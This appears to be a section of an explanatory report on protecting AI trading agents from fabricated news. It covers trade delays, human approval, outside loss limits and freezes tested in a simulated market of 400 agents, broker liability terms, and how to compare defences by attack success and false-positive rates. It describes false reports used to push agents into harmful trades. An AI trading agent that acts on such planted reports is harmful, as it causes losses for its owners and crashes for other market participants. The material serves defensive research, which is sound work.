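Delaying a trade gives other people time to expose a false report. Ten minutes would have been enough to avoid trading on the White House hoax in 2013, but not on the Emulex press release. But if the news is true and half of Halden's 2% rise happens while the agent waits, the owner gives up $160 on a $16,000 purchase.

Human approval also delays trades, but a person can telephone the company or notice that nobody else has reported the story. However, the person may have read the same false report, may approve trades out of habit, or may be asleep when true news arrives. No published test seems to measure how often owners reject trades that an agent proposes in response to fabricated news.

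### Loss limits that stop trading

A loss limit should not depend on the model that made the bad trade. Wang and Saxena found no stop-loss or position limit outside the language model in any of the seven published trading systems whose code they examined. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss price is a field that the model itself fills in. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

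They tested outside controls in their simulated market, where 400 agents, each holding 300 shares, received the false report of an SEC investigation. The table shows the average largest price fall when the agents traded like DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Control | Largest price fall |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Ten-minute freeze on new orders after a sudden price fall | 1.1% |
| Position cap, and no more trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% |
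| No trading on the report without a second source | 0.1% |

The loss limit was less effective because many agents sold before they had lost 3%. The second-source rule did best partly because the simulation assumed that nobody would confirm the false report. When that rule failed for half of the agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs. Combining the freeze with the position and loss limits prevented all of those crashes.

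A limit that stops trading worked much better than one that sells the position. When the researchers replaced the 3% trading halt with an automatic sale at the same loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each sale set off others, as in the earlier stop-loss example.

The freeze also interrupted trading when nothing was wrong. It stopped 400 agents 0.6 times per calm hour if they traded like DeepSeek, and 2.4 times if they traded like Gemini 3.5 Flash. Raising the threshold for a freeze reduced these interruptions.

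The controls also helped after true bad news. When the company's value fell by 8%, unrestricted agents pushed the share price about 10% below that new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. The benefit of the controls depends on restraining the whole group. An owner who freezes one account can't stop the other 399 agents from selling, and might have done better by selling before them.

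### Who bears the loss?

Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for an agent's trades. Its *Agentic Trading overview* treats every investment decision by an agent as the customer's own, and its *Friday Agent Agreement* assigns gains, losses, fees and tax consequences to the customer. In *Put institutional power to work*, the company warns that agent trading may be hard to monitor or stop in real time, and denies responsibility for losses from agents' decisions.

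The main built-in limit is a separate account. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains that the agent can trade only with the money the customer puts in that account, although it can read details of the customer's other accounts. This limits the total loss but not how much of that money a single trade can use. An agent with $20,000 in the account could spend $16,000 on one trade because of a false report.

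Customers can review trades before they are made, but an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. The comparison site Finder reports in a guide that approvals are on by default, and that about 200,000 customers had opened these accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion in total. That is about $8,000 per customer over the whole period, so the earlier assumption of $16,000 for a single trade is probably too high for most customers.

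Finder also compared the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five made the customer bear investment losses. Their limits on agents differ more. Coinbase provides a separate account and lets customers cap the size of trades, while Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account. Public asks customers to approve each agent before it starts.

In the US, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces up to $500,000 in missing assets per customer when a broker fails, but it does not cover a bad purchase by an agent.

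Limits on transaction size can protect customers from ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. According to Finder, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde meant to send a stranger a small tip in February 2026 but sent its entire cryptocurrency holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars. The bot had no connection to any of the five companies. A cap on payment size would have reduced the loss without anyone needing to detect the cause of the mistake.

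### Comparing defences fairly

A defence can stop every attack by blocking all news. Researchers therefore need to report both the attack success rate and the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine inputs that the defence wrongly blocks or discounts.

Suppose one filter blocks 90% of false reports and 30% of true ones, while another blocks 60% of false ones and 2% of true ones. If an agent receives 10 false reports and 1,000 true ones, the stricter filter stops three more false reports but also blocks 280 more true ones. These numbers alone don't show which filter is better at telling true from false, because either could be set to block more or fewer reports.

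To compare the filters fairly, researchers could loosen the stricter one until it also blocks only 2% of true reports. If it then catches just 40% of the false ones, the other filter is better at that false-positive rate. The ranking might change at a rate of 10%, so Wang and Saxena recommend testing a range of settings and plotting attack success against the false-positive rate.

As in tests of richer inputs, the genuine news should include dramatic reports, and the defended and undefended agents should face the same attacks. Wang and Saxena suggest reference rates of 62% for the undefended agent and 10% for the aggregator, but the 62% comes from their larger test on 15 stocks. In the eight-stock test that produced the aggregator's result, the single agent's rate was 75%.

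Wang and Saxena propose five defences for their news-reading agent but measured only the aggregator. They also describe an example defence that filters the text, scores each item's trustworthiness using other evidence and limits the trade accordingly, but report no results for it. They simulated second-source checks by assuming how well the checks would work, and did not test them on real news feeds. Acting only on claims that a company has digitally signed would be even harder to test, because the infrastructure for this does not yet exist.
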